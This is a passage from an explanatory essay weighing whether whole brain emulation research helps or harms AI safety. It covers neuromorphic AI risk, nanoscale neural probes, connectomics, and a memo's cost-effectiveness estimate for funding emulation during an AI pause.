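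The essay compares this with AI alignment research. It argues that researchers who worked openly on advanced AI to make it safe have made AI more capable but have not solved the alignment problem.

The essay discusses several ways to avoid repeating this. A secret project might keep its results to itself until it had a whole emulation, but according to the essay, such a large and long project would probably leak. A team might try to copy the brain without understanding it, as Hanson proposed. But it would still have to test its methods on small pieces, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a chunk of cortex. A team could also leave out learning to avoid discovering the brain's learning rules. The resulting emulation might be accurate for half a minute but not for ten minutes, so it would be about as useful as existing language models.

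There is already demand for this kind of knowledge. The essay describes Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect brain data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". At $30 million a year, emulation research would take almost 17 years to spend that much.

People have long disagreed about how useful partial knowledge of the brain would be. Another participant in the online discussion of the 2011 report saw no reason to expect neuromorphic AI first, arguing that understanding a neuron doesn't show how to build a mind any more than understanding a transistor does. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that some of its parts are simpler than the whole.

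Neuroscience has so far contributed very little to modern AI, which the essay attributes to the limited progress of neuroscience itself. That may be right, but AI built from scratch is improving quickly without it. Algorithms borrowed from the brain would matter most if AI research stalled, or if a pause restricted AI research but not brain research. Emulation also has the best chance of arriving first in those situations.

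### Probes small enough for a synapse

Bostrom concluded that it might be better to promote AI from scratch even if emulation is safer, because work on emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI. In 2017, Eth accepted this as a general rule but proposed an exception for nanoscale neural probes. A great many of these probes would work at once to record chemical and electrical activity inside the cells of a living brain, which nobody can do yet.

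He argues that much of the brain's work takes place inside cells and synapses. Dead tissue shows structure but no activity, and cells in a dish may behave differently from cells in a brain. He therefore thinks emulation is unlikely without probes. Neuromorphic AI needs them less, because its makers only want general principles and can invent a substitute for anything they don't understand. It therefore benefits if neuroscience advances while probes lag behind, whereas emulation gains more if the probes come early.

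Probes would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with AI from scratch, which looks like a serious drawback. Eth replies that a small push is more likely to change which technology arrives first when the expected dates are close. Suppose neuromorphic AI is due in 2060, emulation in 2063 and AI from scratch in 2080. If probes bring emulation forward by eight years and neuromorphic AI by four, emulation arrives first, in 2055, and neuromorphic AI follows in 2056. AI from scratch would not have arrived first in either case. But if AI from scratch is due in 2032, it arrives first even with the probes, and they do nothing for safety.

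Sandberg and Bostrom thought destructive scanning and laboratory experiments could together provide enough information for emulation, and Schons's plan doesn't depend on nanoscale probes either. If they are right, probes are less of a special requirement for emulation than Eth supposes. Probes that could record how synapses change as an animal learns would also be an excellent way to discover the brain's learning rules, the knowledge that most worries opponents of emulation.

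### The case for wiring maps

Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, might be an exception, because people can do it without trying to reverse-engineer how the brain learns. It cites a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, "Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective" ("x-risk" means existential risk).

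A connectome doesn't show the rules by which synapses change, which makes it harder to build an emulation from but safer to publish. It might still help, for example, someone trying to give an AI a humanlike concern for people, because it would show how the hypothalamus and brainstem, which help to produce drives such as hunger and attachment to others, connect to the rest of the brain.

The essay calls the case for mapping only slightly persuasive. It argues that mapping must produce powerful partial emulations on the way to a true emulation, and misses the great benefit if it never gets there. This assumes that a finished emulation is the only large benefit, but a better understanding of human motives would help without one. A LessWrong reply agrees with most of the essay but predicts that whole-brain connectomics will do more good than harm, and lists certain connectomics projects among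 the work its writer is most enthusiastic about.

### What $100 million would buy

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the benefit of spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives. The memo looks at the situation it considers most favourable, in which human-level AI exists, the world has agreed to stop developing it further, and researchers take 12 months to build emulations with it. In this scenario, the pause could collapse at any time.

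Earlier spending shortens those 12 months only a little, because the AI could redo most of the work better. If human-level AI is ten years away, the memo assumes that the whole field will spend $600 million by then and save two months. The donor's $100 million is about 15 per cent of the total, so it saves about 0.3 months, or nine days. If human-level AI is anywhere from three to twenty years away, the donor's money saves between 0.1 and 0.3 months.

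Let T be the months needed without the grant and Δ the months it saves. Let h be the rate at which pauses collapse, so that 1/h is their average length. If h is constant, a pause lasts at least t months with probability e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The grant matters only if the pause collapses in the last Δ months before T. If it collapses earlier, emulations come too late even with the grant, and if it collapses later, they would have come in time anyway. The probability that the grant matters is therefore

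e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT).

As h rises, a collapse in those particular days becomes more likely, but the pause becomes less likely to last that long. The slope of the right-hand side with respect to h is Δ(1 − hT)e^(−hT), which is zero when h = 1/T. The gain is then at its highest:

Δ/(eT) = 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

A pause that lasts 12 months on average has a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 12 months and about a 2.5 per cent chance of collapsing in any given nine days. Multiplying the two gives a 0.9 per cent chance that it survives for 12 months and then collapses within the next nine days.

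| Average length of the pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from arriving 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

For small savings, the gain is at most about 37 per cent of the fraction of time saved. Nine days is 2.5 per cent of a year, so the gain is less than one percentage point. A grant that cut the time needed by a tenth could add nearly four percentage points, whether the work took one year or twenty. The result therefore depends mainly on the guess that early spending would save only nine days.

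The limit also depends on the risk of collapse being constant. If a treaty came up for renewal after exactly 12 months and emulations were due a week later, saving nine days would bring them in before the renewal, which could be decisive. But funders would have to know both dates in advance. If the first emulation were equally likely to arrive at any point in a 12-month period, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance that nine days made the difference.

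The memo lowers the gain to 0.3 per cent, since the pause probably won't have the ideal length. It then gives a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a pause, and assumes that in this case having them in time would reduce existential risk by ten percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003.

The memo concludes that the investment is probably not cost-effective, though the price isn't obviously bad. A three-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive amounts to 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each. The memo makes a stronger case for spending the first $10 million, which it estimates would save half as much time for a tenth of the price, than for spending $1 billion, which would save only half a month.

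### What supporters can reply

Supporters of bringing emulation forward can first question the 1 per cent chance given to a pause and useful emulations. Raising it to 10 per cent makes the final result ten times as large.

The pause could also start earlier. If governments stopped AI development while emulation was still 20 years away, human-level AI would not make earlier emulation work obsolete. If the pause lasted 18 years on average, funding that cut the 20 years to 16 could raise the chance of finishing before it ended by about eight percentage points. This case is much stronger than the memo's, but it requires an extraordinarily long pause. Donors could also wait until the pause began, so early money would matter mainly for things that are slow to build up, such as trained people and working laboratories.

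Emulation research might help with AI before anyone finishes an emulation. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* claims that this research could improve our understanding of human nature in a way that makes alignment possible, though it acknowledges that researchers disagree on the best path to emulation. The 2023 workshop suggested using the technology to give AI more human feedback and to supervise it on a larger scale.

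According to the memo, AI developers probably don't need an emulation to learn what people value, since they already have language models and can interview people without killing them. But the memo acknowledges that discoveries about the brain's reward circuits, or about how people form values, would come long before a complete emulation. The benefits that supporters expect could therefore arrive in time. The partial emulations that opponents fear would also come early, so a funder would have to choose projects that reveal more about what people want than about how they learn.

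Medicine is a simpler reason to fund the research, because patients benefit whether or not emulation comes before AI. The proposed model of glial cells, for instance, was meant to help researchers test ideas about how those cells contribute to disease. The medical case justifies much of the science that emulation needs, but a funder who cared mainly about patients would choose projects disease by disease and might never pay to scan a whole human brain.
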